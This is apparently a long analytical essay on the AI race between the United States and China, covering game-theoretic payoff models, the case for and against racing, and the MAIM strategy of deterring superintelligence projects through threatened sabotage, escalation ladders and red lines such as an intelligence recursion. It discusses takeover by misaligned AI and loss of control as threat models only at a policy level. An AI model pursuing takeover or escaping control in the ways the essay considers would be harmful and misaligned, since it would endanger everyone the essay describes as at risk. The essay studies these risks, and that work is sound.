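- *π* is the probability that the AGI is aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals its maker intended. It rises with time spent on safety research.
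- *D* is the damage a misaligned AGI would do to each player.
- *S* is the follower's share of the benefits, which Tan takes to be about zero.

With *S* at zero, the player who deploys first expects *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*. The follower expects −(1 − *π*)*D*, because a catastrophe would hit it just as hard. The catastrophe term is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. A player therefore does better by leading whenever *V* is greater than *I*/*π*, no matter how bad the catastrophe would be.

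Tan contrasts this with a nuclear first strike. A state that waits in a nuclear standoff survives, so its payoff from waiting is about zero. It should strike only if the value of a successful strike exceeds

*V** = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*

Here *π* is the probability that the strike destroys the rival's arsenal before it can retaliate, *D* is the damage from retaliation and *I* is the cost of the strike. If *I* = 1 and *D* = 100, the two thresholds are:

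| *π* | Value needed for a nuclear first strike | Value needed to deploy AGI first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 12 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 102 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 910 | 10 |

If *D* rises to 1,000, the nuclear threshold in the middle row rises to 1,002, but the AGI threshold stays at 2. This is why Tan thinks the logic of MAD fails for AI.

The deploying player breaks even only when *V* reaches the figure in the nuclear column, because the same formula applies. At *π* = 0.5, a player would therefore deploy an AGI for any prize worth between 2 and 102, even though it expected the AGI to do it more harm than good. Tan calls this range the suicide region, which widens as *D* grows.

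Safety-minded people can make matters worse. Suppose a company thinks its own AGI has a 60% chance of being aligned and its rival's only 50%. If the damage from a misaligned AGI, *D*, is 100, deploying first reduces the expected damage by 10, so the company would go first even if the AGI were worth nothing to it. The rival may believe the same about itself.

The weak point is what each player expects to happen if it waits. Tan compares leading with following, so somebody always deploys, and *p* is zero in the terms of the worked example. Tan acknowledges that the model describes a race already under way. Abraham and colleagues model the choice before the race starts.

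The incentives change once the model allows both players to wait. With *V* = 50 and *π* = 0.5, the player who deploys expects −26 and the follower expects −50, but if neither deploys, both get 0. If both try to deploy and a coin toss decides who is first, each expects −38. This is a stag hunt again, and waiting is the better choice if the rival is at least 32% likely to wait too. The suicide region exists for players who assume their rival won't wait, but it doesn't show that this assumption is justified.

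Whether fear helps depends on the same assumption. Roussel and colleagues expect growing concern about losing control to make a mutual pause more attractive. Tan expects even a serious AI accident to have little effect unless it leads governments to change the payoffs, for example by making the winner share the benefits. With Tan's figures, the follower would need almost half of them. Fear probably encourages restraint when both sides can see a way to stop together, but makes them hurry when each is sure the other will carry on.

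### Whether the loser could still strike back

The contrast with nuclear weapons arises partly because Tan has the nuclear state that waits assume its rival won't attack, while the AI developer that waits assumes its rival will deploy. If a state expected a nuclear attack whatever it did, waiting would look terrible too. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* treats the nuclear standoff as a stag hunt for this reason. In its example, striking first slightly weakens the enemy's attack, and a state should strike if it thinks an attack is more than two thirds likely.

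Tan's other reason for the contrast is that the loser of an AI race has no second strike, because an aligned AGI would give its owner complete domination. But a nuclear power that loses the race will still have its warheads when the winner switches on its system. The political scientist James Fearon discusses this in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), Fearon thinks that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces from AI-assisted attack, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures.

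A small chance of retaliation greatly changes Tan's result. Suppose after the winner's AGI works, there is a 10% chance that the loser retaliates and does damage worth 100. At *π* = 0.5, the prize needed to justify deploying first then rises from 2 to 12. Only the winner suffers this damage, so it doesn't cancel out as the shared catastrophe does.

Rivals might not believe such a threat. A government might well hesitate to start a nuclear war because a rival had switched on a computer system, and by the time it felt sure of the danger, its forces might no longer be safe. Rendall and colleagues also repeat a warning that people speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

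Tan's assumption therefore looks wrong on the day of deployment, at least between nuclear powers, but it could become true later. The length of the delay matters a great deal, because a state that loses the race but keeps its deterrent for a year has time to bargain.

### The case for racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, reduce the case for it to four claims: AGI is feasible soon, whoever controls it first will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a country's safety depends on who that is, and some rival is already racing or soon will be. If all four are true, *p* is low, and a state that holds back can expect an outcome close to the 0 in the worked example. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in his 2024 essays, writing that "the free world's very survival will be at stake."

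Even a large risk to humanity may not stop a state from racing. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which also argues against racing, concedes this with an example. The United States believes that it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if the United States doesn't. It considers Chinese domination as bad as losing control, so if it cares above all about its own survival, it will build superintelligence.

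Supporters of racing add that it may be less dangerous than it looks. Safety researchers need powerful models to study and to help with their research, so slowing AI would also slow safety work. Earlier AGI would also mean earlier cures and faster growth. Kreps argues, in the same RAND volume as Fearon's chapter, that faster development could make relations between the great powers more stable.

The best argument for racing may be that a large lead gives the leader time to be cautious. The model by Armstrong and colleagues offers some support for this, since the winner's safety level rises with its lead over the second team. On this view, everyone is safer with one careful country well ahead than with two careful countries running level. But the lead has to be longer than the delays that caution requires. A country that is a few months ahead loses its whole lead if it pauses for a few months.

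### The case that racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman argue that the racers' own assumptions make racing a bad idea. If superintelligence would let its owner dominate everyone, rivals that understand this have a reason to attack the project before it is finished. The racer could avoid an attack if its rivals hadn't noticed the danger, but then it would have no need to race. It could try to keep the project secret, but data centres and supply chains are hard to hide. Or its rivals might hold off because they expected to win themselves, but then the race would be so close that nobody could spare time for safety. If rivals can steal the work, the racer loses its lead, and if they can't, they have more reason to attack.

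According to this argument, a state can gain a decisive lead only if AI improves extremely fast, since rivals would otherwise catch up or intervene. But very fast improvement also leaves the least time to develop ways of controlling the system. Even if a state wins and keeps control, the few officials or executives in charge of a system that can defeat every foreign army could also use it against their own legislature. An American victory might therefore end democracy in the United States.

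The part about war is the least certain. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war over a rival's ostensibly harmless activity. They think war becomes more likely if an intelligence explosion is clearly under way. The argument about control doesn't depend on how a rival reacts, so it is harder for supporters of racing to answer. Someone who expects a decisive lead has to expect rapid progress, and so can't count on having plenty of time to make the system safe.

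Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that solving alignment wouldn't remove the other dangers. They list five risks: takeover by misaligned AI, misuse of AI by whoever controls it, preventive war, disruptions that pile up until society collapses, and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. If each independently had a 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 23%. The true figure could be higher or lower, since AI that obeys its owner perfectly is less likely to take over but easier to misuse.

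Critics of racing argue that it hinders safety research even if that research needs powerful models. A race that doubles the speed of progress halves the time researchers have to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Much safety work also consists of testing whether a system is dangerous, which achieves little if competitive pressure keeps the developer from stopping when a system fails.

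Their payoff tables are less convincing than these arguments. They start from a prisoner's dilemma in which a state gets 3 for mutual restraint, 4 for racing alone, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for restraint alone. They lower the payoff of a mutual race to 1 because it is so dangerous, and the payoff of racing alone to 3 because a lead might not be decisive, then say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with these numbers, racing is better if the rival races and just as good if the rival holds back, so restraint is equally good only if a state is certain that its rival will hold back.

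So their case also depends on the claim that a state's choice affects what its rival does. A government that races gives its rival a reason to race, and one that holds back can use diplomacy or threats to persuade the rival to do the same. The worked example left this out because each side chose without knowing the other's choice. In the version where a lone racer gets 9, if B is 70% likely to hold back when A does but only 20% likely to when A races, restraint is worth 5.6 to A and racing is worth 4.2. Restraint is then the better choice even in what would otherwise be a prisoner's dilemma, as long as B can see what A is doing and still has time to respond.

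Katzke and Futerman go further and think that states need very little trust. In their illustrative payoffs, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Restraint is then the better choice if the rival is more than about 11% likely to hold back. They conclude that verification could be far from perfect and that enforcement would hardly be needed. These conclusions depend on their assumption that a state that wins the race outright gets only a fifth of what it would get from mutual restraint. A treaty also has to work for the many governments that would not accept that valuation.

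### The numbers nobody has measured

The chance of a catastrophe matters in almost all of these models, and nobody has measured it. Roussel and colleagues base their figure of 15% on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, but these are opinions about something that has never happened. If the chance in their model is 5% instead, a catastrophe must be at least 2.9 times as bad as winning is good, rather than 1.6 times, for evenly matched rivals to sustain a mutual pause.

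Nobody knows how much extra research time would improve safety, either. In Tan's model, the chance of alignment rises with research time along a smooth curve, so if one year gave a 50% chance, two years would give 75%. The curve is an assumption, and nobody has estimated how steep it is. Armstrong and colleagues' model depends on another unknown, how much speed a team gains by being careless. It may be very little if careful engineering also makes better products.

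The payoffs are just as uncertain. They depend on how much the winner gains, what the loser keeps, and how a government weighs defeat against the death of everyone. A faster intelligence explosion would make a lead more valuable and the system harder to control, so it could increase both the incentive to race and the danger of racing.

Governments can't change some of these quantities, because they are facts about the technology. A government has more influence over *p*, because it can let a rival see what it is doing. It also has more influence over what a rival would gain by racing alone, and Hendrycks and colleagues want states to reduce that gain by threatening sabotage.

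## How deterrence by sabotage is meant to work

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025, a few months after the congressional commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They thought other countries would sabotage such a project before it could succeed, and that the expectation of sabotage could keep everyone from trying.

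### Why a bid for dominance invites sabotage

A state that builds superintelligence alone can dominate its rivals if it keeps control of the system, but the system threatens everybody if the state loses control. The rivals' survival is at risk either way, so Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to disable the project before it is finished, and a state that foresees this has little reason to start.

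A controlled system threatens a rival more when its owner is further ahead. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an essay from an AI policy think tank, considers whether China would expect to be "near-totally disempowered" if only the United States had superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party had fallen or China was no longer a great power. A rival has a strong motive to attack if it expects this, but much less if it can keep up with the leader.

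Promises of good behaviour wouldn't help much. As Hendrycks and Khoja point out, an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. They think a recursion would alarm even a country's allies, who would also be in danger if it got out of control.

It is less clear that a state that expects sabotage will hold back. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that a state would be about as badly off if it stopped as if it were attacked, since it would lose its programme either way. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states should tie the threat to especially risky methods, above all a recursion, so that rivals turn to safer ones. A state that avoided the risky methods could then keep the rest of its AI industry, which it would risk losing if it used them.

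Denying a state superintelligence may not be enough to deter it from trying, so the threat probably has to include some punishment as well. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state's ordinary AI industry is worth 5 to it and sole control of superintelligence would be worth another 20. If sabotage destroys only the superintelligence project, and the project costs little, the state should always try, because at worst it keeps the 5. If it would also lose the ordinary industry in a failed bid, perhaps because both use the same data centres, it should hold back once sabotage is more than 80% likely to work. If a failed bid would also start a wider conflict that does it damage worth 15, that threshold drops to 50%.

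If the threat of sabotage works, it slows everyone down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum contrast this with a race, in which each side wants to slow its rival but speeds up its own work.

### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses in an escalation ladder, from mild to severe:

1. Espionage, to find out what a rival is building.
2. Covert sabotage, which quietly delays the project or spoils its results.
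3. Overt cyberattacks, which disrupt the project in a way the rival can see.
4. Physical attacks on data centres.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja regard physical attacks as a last resort and probably unnecessary. Milder interventions also serve as warnings. If a rival carries on, they want other states to step up their interventions gradually, so that the rival learns how far those states are prepared to go. Meanwhile, the rival has to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research.

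The ladder can deter states only if they know roughly what would trigger it. Hendrycks and Khoja agree with critics that "AGI" is too vague a threshold to shape a rival's expectations. They propose an intelligence recursion as the red line, which they think would clearly warrant disruption.

Hendrycks and Khoja don't think every red line has to be exact. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. This is weak evidence that vague threats deter, since nobody knows whether a rival wanted to attack the grid. They also compare red lines to legal terms such as "reasonable", which constrain people even though no statute defines them precisely. But courts settle disputes about what is reasonable, and rival states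 have no such court. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on continuing talks to clear up the ambiguity and, if talks fail, on early acts of sabotage to show that a rival has crossed a line.

A company could also cross this line without its government deciding to seek dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most leading AI companies are planning for a recursion. A foreign government might well treat a company's recursion as a national project, because the company's own government could take it over.

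*Suicidal Compassion* (Hendrycks, 2026) warns that some people inside AI companies are utilitarians, who judge actions by the total happiness they produce, and who imagine a cosmos filled with blissful AIs. Hendrycks thinks they might risk human extinction to achieve it. If he is right, the fear of a shared catastrophe won't restrain them, but foreign sabotage could still stop their project, and the threat of it might persuade their government to step in.

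### Whether the standoff already exists

MAIM is partly a description of the world and partly a proposal for managing it. Hendrycks and colleagues call it the default situation because they think states already have the motive and the means to sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence. On this view, the standoff doesn't require a treaty, but leaders do have to recognise that they are in it.

There is fairly good evidence that states have the means to sabotage rivals' AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja note that the most advanced AI development requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that they are hard to build underground. Most AI companies have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* also predicts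 that data centres will attract more attention from adversaries that want to harm their rivals.

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a state could protect its project from sabotage in time. They estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one. Rivals could interfere during construction, and even a finished bunker would be open to hackers and disloyal employees. The delay might also erase the lead the state was trying to protect. But this argument is about the next few years. A state that didn't mind starting late, or that already had a large lead, might be able to accept the delay.

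There is less evidence that states have the will to carry out sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that intelligence agencies and cyber commands need little justification, since their job already includes spying on rivals and preparing to disrupt their technology. They also expect Chinese analysts to understand the stakes as well as American analysts do. But although these agencies routinely prepare attacks, they do not routinely carry them out against nuclear powers.

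Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang were more cautious in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, writing that they expect MAIM to "become the default regime." Hendrycks and Khoja also concede that most people don't yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation. They expect this to change, and note that MAD would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that either government sees the contest this way yet. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay ahead. Most reports on Chinese official thinking suggest that Chinese experts expect a gradual competition in which applying AI widely matters as much as having the best model.

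Some American thinking has since moved closer to MAIM. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* that in September 2026 an Obama-era national security adviser called for the United States to start preparing drills in response to China's AI development and to consider military strikes on Chinese data centres. One former official's report is not government policy, but it shows that the idea has spread beyond the people who proposed it.

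It therefore seems too early to call MAIM the existing situation. AI projects are already vulnerable, but a state is deterred only if it expects an attack. A government that has never considered the possibility will go ahead with its project, and may be surprised by a rival's response.

### Keeping the standoff stable

Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that a sabotage standoff is risky if states do nothing to stabilize it. A state with poor information might attack a harmless project or panic at a sudden advance. Russia, whose AI industry is weak, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models. They think the pursuit of superintelligence creates these dangers and that critics wrongly blame MAIM for them. They propose several measures to reduce the dangers.

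Hendrycks and colleagues want each state to communicate its escalation ladder, so that a rival that suffers a limited cyberattack doesn't mistake it for the start of a war. They also want states to get better at disabling AI projects by cyberattack, which would make missiles less necessary. And they would put large data centres far from cities, as the nuclear powers did with many missile silos, so that a physical attack would kill fewer people.

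The other measures would help states tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one. Hendrycks and colleagues would use the threat of sabotage to press rivals for transparency and inspections, so that states didn't have to rely on spies alone. They suggest that AI systems could carry out some inspections and report only whether a site was complying, without revealing its secrets. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliably observing a rival's progress is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge, which would make inspections more important.

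Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. MAIM depends on this, since rivals cannot deter a project they cannot sabotage. A well-protected data centre therefore undermines MAIM much as a missile shield undermines MAD. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which they consider dangerously unstable.

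Two alternatives from RAND take nearly the opposite approach. Mazarr would hide, disperse and defend the American AI industry so that no one could cripple it with a first strike. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want to make AI infrastructure more resilient, in order to deter conflict without disrupting American progress. Both proposals draw on what stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

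The two approaches would be hard to combine. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a rival hardens its project and ignores demands for talks and transparency, other states will have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. But a state with no wish to dominate anyone would also protect its data centres if foreign governments were sabotaging them. Because of this security dilemma, hardening is poor evidence of hostility. Refusing inspections is somewhat better evidence, unless the inspections would also help an attacker choose targets.

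### The other two aims and the rejected plans

Deterrence is one of three parts of the strategy, along with nonproliferation and competitiveness. The Washington Times (2025) quotes Hendrycks comparing them to the American approach in the Cold War, which combined deterrence, efforts to keep nuclear material from rogue actors, and containment of the Soviet Union. With China, he said, the equivalent of containment "largely looks like strategic competition."

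Nonproliferation is aimed mainly at terrorists and rogue states, which may have too little to lose for threats to deter them. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track advanced chips, protect the files of trained models from theft, and make sure models refuse to help with dangerous tasks such as building biological weapons. These measures also support deterrence, because a threat to sabotage large, visible projects would do little to stop a group with a hidden stock of smuggled chips.

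Competitiveness means using AI to strengthen a country's economy and armed forces. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that the United States make more advanced chips at home, because it depends heavily on factories in Taiwan that China might seize or destroy. Mazarr describes competitiveness as ensuring that others don't reach superintelligence first. That goal would conflict with deterrence, which aims to stop anyone from reaching superintelligence alone. The strategy is consistent only if states can compete hard in ordinary AI without starting a recursion, and if rivals can tell the difference.

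Hendrycks and colleagues compare their strategy with three others, which they reject:

- **A hands-off approach** would put no restrictions on AI companies, chip sales or the release of models. Its supporters fear that regulation would help China win, and some think AI favours defenders anyway. Hendrycks and colleagues think it generally favours attackers, so they expect unrestricted access to arm terrorists as well as rivals. A hands-off government would also do nothing to prevent a loss of control.
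- **A voluntary moratorium** would stop AI development either now or when models reach some dangerous capability. Apart from the military appeal of those capabilities, Hendrycks and colleagues object that neither side could check whether the other had really stopped. Each would suspect secret work and continue its own.
- **A monopoly project** would be a national effort like the one the congressional commission recommended. Hendrycks and colleagues think this assumes that rivals would accept either domination or a risk of extinction without trying to prevent it.

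The objection to a moratorium is weaker if the agreement includes inspections and penalties. Hendrycks and Khoja want agreements of that kind, but they object to pauses that rely on goodwill.

### How MAIM differs from MAD

The name invites a comparison with nuclear deterrence, but Hendrycks and Khoja say that the two work quite differently:

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response | A nuclear attack | An AI project that looks like an imminent threat |
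| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What the response does | Devastates the attacker's country | Disables the project, at least at first |
| Who must be identifiable | The attacker, so that the victim can retaliate | The project, but not necessarily the saboteur |
| What must stay vulnerable | Each side's population | Each side's most dangerous AI projects |
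| What must survive | Enough weapons to retaliate | The ability to sabotage |
| What counts as success | No nuclear war | No destabilising superintelligence for some years |

MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction mainly in relying on preemption instead of retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That example shows that states sometimes attack a technology before a rival has finished developing it. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas China, Russia and the United States do.

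Hendrycks and Khoja use preemption to answer Wildeford and Delaney, who doubt that states could retaliate reliably or work out who had attacked them. Under MAIM, a state can sabotage a project it finds threatening without waiting to be attacked, so deterrence doesn't depend on retaliation. The risk of sabotage can also deter a state that wouldn't know whom to blame. This answer works well for stopping a project but less well for the ladder, because sabotage that looks like an ordinary technical fault doesn't warn anybody. To send a warning, the saboteur has to reveal that the damage was deliberate and what it was for, though it can stay anonymous.

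Mazarr thinks the analogy gets MAD backwards. He argues that the nuclear peace rested on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike, while MAIM bases stability on a standing threat of first strikes. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the structures differ but find it unhelpful to judge MAIM by MAD's assumptions. They point out that MAD has survived despite several strains on those assumptions.

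Mazarr's point still matters because it affects how much time leaders have. A state with a secure second-strike force can wait to see whether a reported attack is real. Under MAIM, a state that waits too long may no longer be able to stop its rival, so it has a reason to act on uncertain information. But mistakes on the lower rungs do much less harm than a mistaken nuclear strike. If a state quietly delays a harmless AI project, the victim loses some months of work. The pressure to act early becomes far more dangerous if only physical attacks are left, which is one reason Hendrycks and colleagues want good cyberweapons and poorly protected projects.

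MAIM also has to last for a much shorter time. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will hold for "some years", until states can move to a more verifiable arrangement. A standoff with a 3% chance of breaking down each year would have about a 14% chance of failing within five years and a 78% chance within fifty. A fairly fragile standoff might therefore be good enough temporarily. But states would have to use those years to build something better, and doing so may seem less urgent while the standoff appears to be working.

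### Aggression or self-defence

Rehman and colleagues call the threat to sabotage a rival's AI "unilateral and coercive." Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this description fits the rival's bid for dominance, and that sabotage is self-defence. They argue that other states could regard an attempt to escape nuclear deterrence as an act of war, and that sabotage could be a proportionate way to preserve the balance of power.

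Part of the dispute concerns timing. Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as preemption, while Mazarr calls it a threat of preventive war. Strategists usually say that a state preempts an attack that is about to happen, but fights a preventive war against a danger that may arise later. Preemption is much easier to justify as self-defence. Disrupting recursive AI development that seems weeks away from superintelligence would come close to preemption. Bombing a half-built data centre because of the AI it might one day run would be preventive war, even if the attacker sincerely felt threatened.

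Even a finished superintelligence isn't an attack, because its owner would still have to decide to use it against someone. A possible loss of control gives rivals a better claim to self-defence, since that danger doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. A neighbour's peaceful motives, for example, don't make it less dangerous to start up an unsafe reactor near the border. But a state can hardly rely on this argument if it plans to run a recursion of its own.

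The same test applies to MAIM as a whole. If self-defence justifies sabotage, the United States has to accept that China may sabotage an American bid for dominance, just as the United States may sabotage a Chinese one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept this, and wrote in TIME that rivals would not stand by if an American monopoly on power was imminent. But in the same article they described MAIM as a framework "designed to maintain strategic advantage", which a Chinese official could reasonably read as an attempt to keep China behind.

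How states answer this question will affect how they respond to sabotage. A government that accepts the rule might complain and then negotiate, as states often do when they catch each other's spies. One that sees itself as the victim of aggression is more likely to retaliate. Mazarr would avoid the problem by having the United States and China formally promise not to preempt each other's AI progress, though he doubts that they trust each other enough for promises alone to work.

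## Where deterrence by sabotage could fail

A threat of sabotage works only if a government can spot the dangerous project, reach it in time, damage it badly enough and accept the risk of a war. David Abecassis, who works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt advanced AI development, thinks the threat could fail at nearly every step. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), his essay on the subject, takes seven conditions from the general literature on deterrence:

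1. The rival can't do the forbidden thing without crossing the red line.
2. Other states can tell when it crosses.
3. They can explain clearly where the line is.
4. The rival believes they are able to carry out the threat.
5. The rival believes they are willing to.
6. The threatened harm outweighs what the rival could gain.
7. The rival's leaders respond to costs and benefits.

Abecassis mainly objects that MAIM's red lines are unclear and hard to monitor, but does not object to threats as such. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, proposed in 2023 that countries agree to stop frontier AI development and be willing to bomb a data centre run in breach of the agreement.

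### What a rival could see

In his AI Frontiers essay on observability, Jason Ross Arnold argues that counting chips and photographing data centres isn't enough to track a rival's AI progress, because new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data can matter just as much. His main example is the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Its developer needed much less money and hardware than American companies use for their best models, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

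The example is less alarming than it sounds, because DeepSeek-R1 surprised people by coming close to the American models, not by overtaking them. An intelligence agency that fails to notice a rival catching up might still notice it pulling far ahead. But Arnold is right that counting chips would not have predicted the model. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also doubts that great powers will recognise the critical threshold before superintelligence arrives.

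Each side would also have to watch many places. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, some of them spread over several sites. He thinks China has an easier job monitoring its rival, because American companies have lax security, while China's government has fewer limits on surveillance at home and close ties to its leading companies. One advantage for American analysts is that Chinese companies publish many of their models for anyone to examine.

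American companies are easier to spy on than Chinese ones. This imbalance may do less harm than one would expect, because the United States has several times as much AI computing power as China, so an American company is more likely to attempt the first recursion. The imbalance would become a serious problem if a Chinese company took the lead.

Even good access might not show how close a company is. METR, with inside access, could only narrow the speedup at Anthropic to between 1.1 and 2.9 times. A foreign agency would have to reach a firmer conclusion from stolen documents and satellite pictures, and its government might have to risk a war based on that conclusion.

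Spies would probably find it easier to detect when people stop directing the research. A company that handed all its research to AI would have to tell hundreds of researchers that their jobs had changed, and at least one of them might talk. A small team could keep the secret better, but it would need a large share of the company's computers, and colleagues would notice if those computers suddenly became unavailable.

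Spying can also make the rivalry worse. Someone who gets close enough to judge a rival's progress can usually steal its methods too, so a government that catches a foreign agent won't know whether the agent came to monitor its work or to steal it. Arnold adds that a state might spread false information to make its own work look less advanced. MAIM would give it a strong reason to do so, because looking advanced invites sabotage.

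### Where to draw the line

Hendrycks and Khoja want states to treat an intelligence recursion as the red line. Abecassis thinks this is about the last point at which anyone could react. A company that already uses AI to write most of its software would need to change very little to let AI run the research too. The recursion might then produce something like a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. Nuclear experts worry about "breakout", the time a country would need to get from permitted activities to a bomb. Abecassis thinks the equivalent time for AI could be too short for any realistic monitoring.

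A rival could also approach the line in small steps, none of which seems worth a crisis, a tactic strategists call salami slicing. Something like this is already happening, though it may not be deliberate. By Anthropic's own estimate, Claude went from leading almost none of the company's research to leading about a quarter of it within six months. It is hard to say at what percentage China should have objected, if it had wanted to. Even at 100%, a company could keep a few people to approve whatever the AI proposed and say that humans were still in charge.

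Moving the line earlier causes different problems. Hendrycks and colleagues also list some critical capabilities to watch for, such as expert-level virology and highly sophisticated cyberattacks. But Abecassis points out that general models tend to improve at many things at once, so a company trying to build a better programmer may also build a better AI researcher. Developers can't reliably predict what the next model will be able to do, and they often find ways to get more out of a model after training it. A company could therefore cross a red line based on capabilities without knowing it was close.

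Abecassis would instead draw the line at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Both are much easier to see, but a line there would also rule out many things that nobody fears.

| Possible red line | How easily a rival could see it | What it would rule out | Time left to react |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the most advanced chips | Easily, since few factories can do it | Most frontier AI and some ordinary computing | Probably years |
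| Gathering huge numbers of chips in data centres | Fairly easily | Most frontier AI, including harmless work | Probably many months |
| Building a model with a dangerous ability | With difficulty before its release | Many general-purpose models | Uncertain |
| Letting AI do AI research without people | With difficulty, mainly through spies or inspectors | Very little ordinary business | Days to years |

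Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states could move the line. If a recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence, states could use the inspections that MAIM encourages to enforce an earlier line with a wider safety margin. They also argue that a line can deter without being exact. The United States, for example, has hinted that it might respond to a destructive enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

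The cyber example probably makes the argument look stronger than it is. Hardly anyone profits from doing 90% of what it would take to provoke a nuclear war, so rivals lose little by staying well away from the line. AI companies, by contrast, earn money and gain on their competitors with every step towards a recursion. A vague line may discourage them from a sudden leap, but it's much less likely to discourage the next small step, particularly if the last ten brought no response.

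Abecassis also argues that the plan is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues want to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but a state can't credibly threaten to punish a violation that it would need inspections to detect. He thinks the only alternative is to threaten things that have no clear connection to dangerous AI, which the rival would probably regard as blackmail.

A less drastic option may be to make a refusal of inspections the trigger, since a refusal is easy to observe. That would solve the logical problem, but most governments would refuse such a demand at first even if they had nothing to hide. Wildeford and Delaney warn that an American president who negotiated under a Chinese threat could look weak at home even if a settlement was in the country's interest.

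### Acting in time

Abecassis and the two defenders of MAIM disagree about whether a recursion would take days to weeks, or months to years. This disagreement matters more because of the escalation ladder, since a state has to wait at each rung to see whether its rival gives in.

Suppose an intelligence agency takes six weeks to notice a recursion and four more to convince its government. The government then tries three mild forms of sabotage and waits two weeks after each, which brings the total to 16 weeks. If the recursion takes a year, 36 weeks remain for harsher measures. If it takes a month, the rival finishes before the agency notices. If research runs at ten times today's pace, the rival makes about three years' worth of today's progress in those 16 weeks.

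A government that expects a fast recursion therefore has a reason to skip the lower rungs of the escalation ladder, even though those rungs make MAIM safer than open conflict. Arnold cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's description of a "fast takeoff" lasting minutes, hours or days. In that case a state would have no time to escalate gradually, so it would have to act before the recursion began or not at all.

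Events so far look more like the slow version. Progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace by October 2026, gradually enough for outside evaluators to study the change as it happened, but people were still directing the research. Hendrycks and Khoja can fairly say that most projections give states some time, though the first recursion may not follow those projections.

States could save time by planting malicious software in a rival's data centres in advance. Hendrycks and Khoja regard such preparation as the normal work of a cyber command. But a rival who found the software couldn't easily tell whether it was meant for an emergency or for an attack the next morning.

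### Delay or defeat

Even a timely attack might only slow the project down. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and keep saved copies, so they can go back to the last good copy if someone tampers with the training. They may not notice the tampering at once, but Abecassis thinks they would usually lose only some of their progress. Software that destroys chips would have to work on several kinds of hardware run by different organisations, and operators could stop it from spreading by turning off the power. Missiles would have to hit enough of the right buildings. Wildeford and Delaney add that a state could rebuild a data centre or move the training somewhere else.

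Abecassis has also watched tabletop exercises in which participants play governments and companies. The American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other covertly. This slowed both projects, but he hadn't yet seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development. He acknowledges that this is a small sample, and a game's results depend partly on what its designers think sabotage can do.

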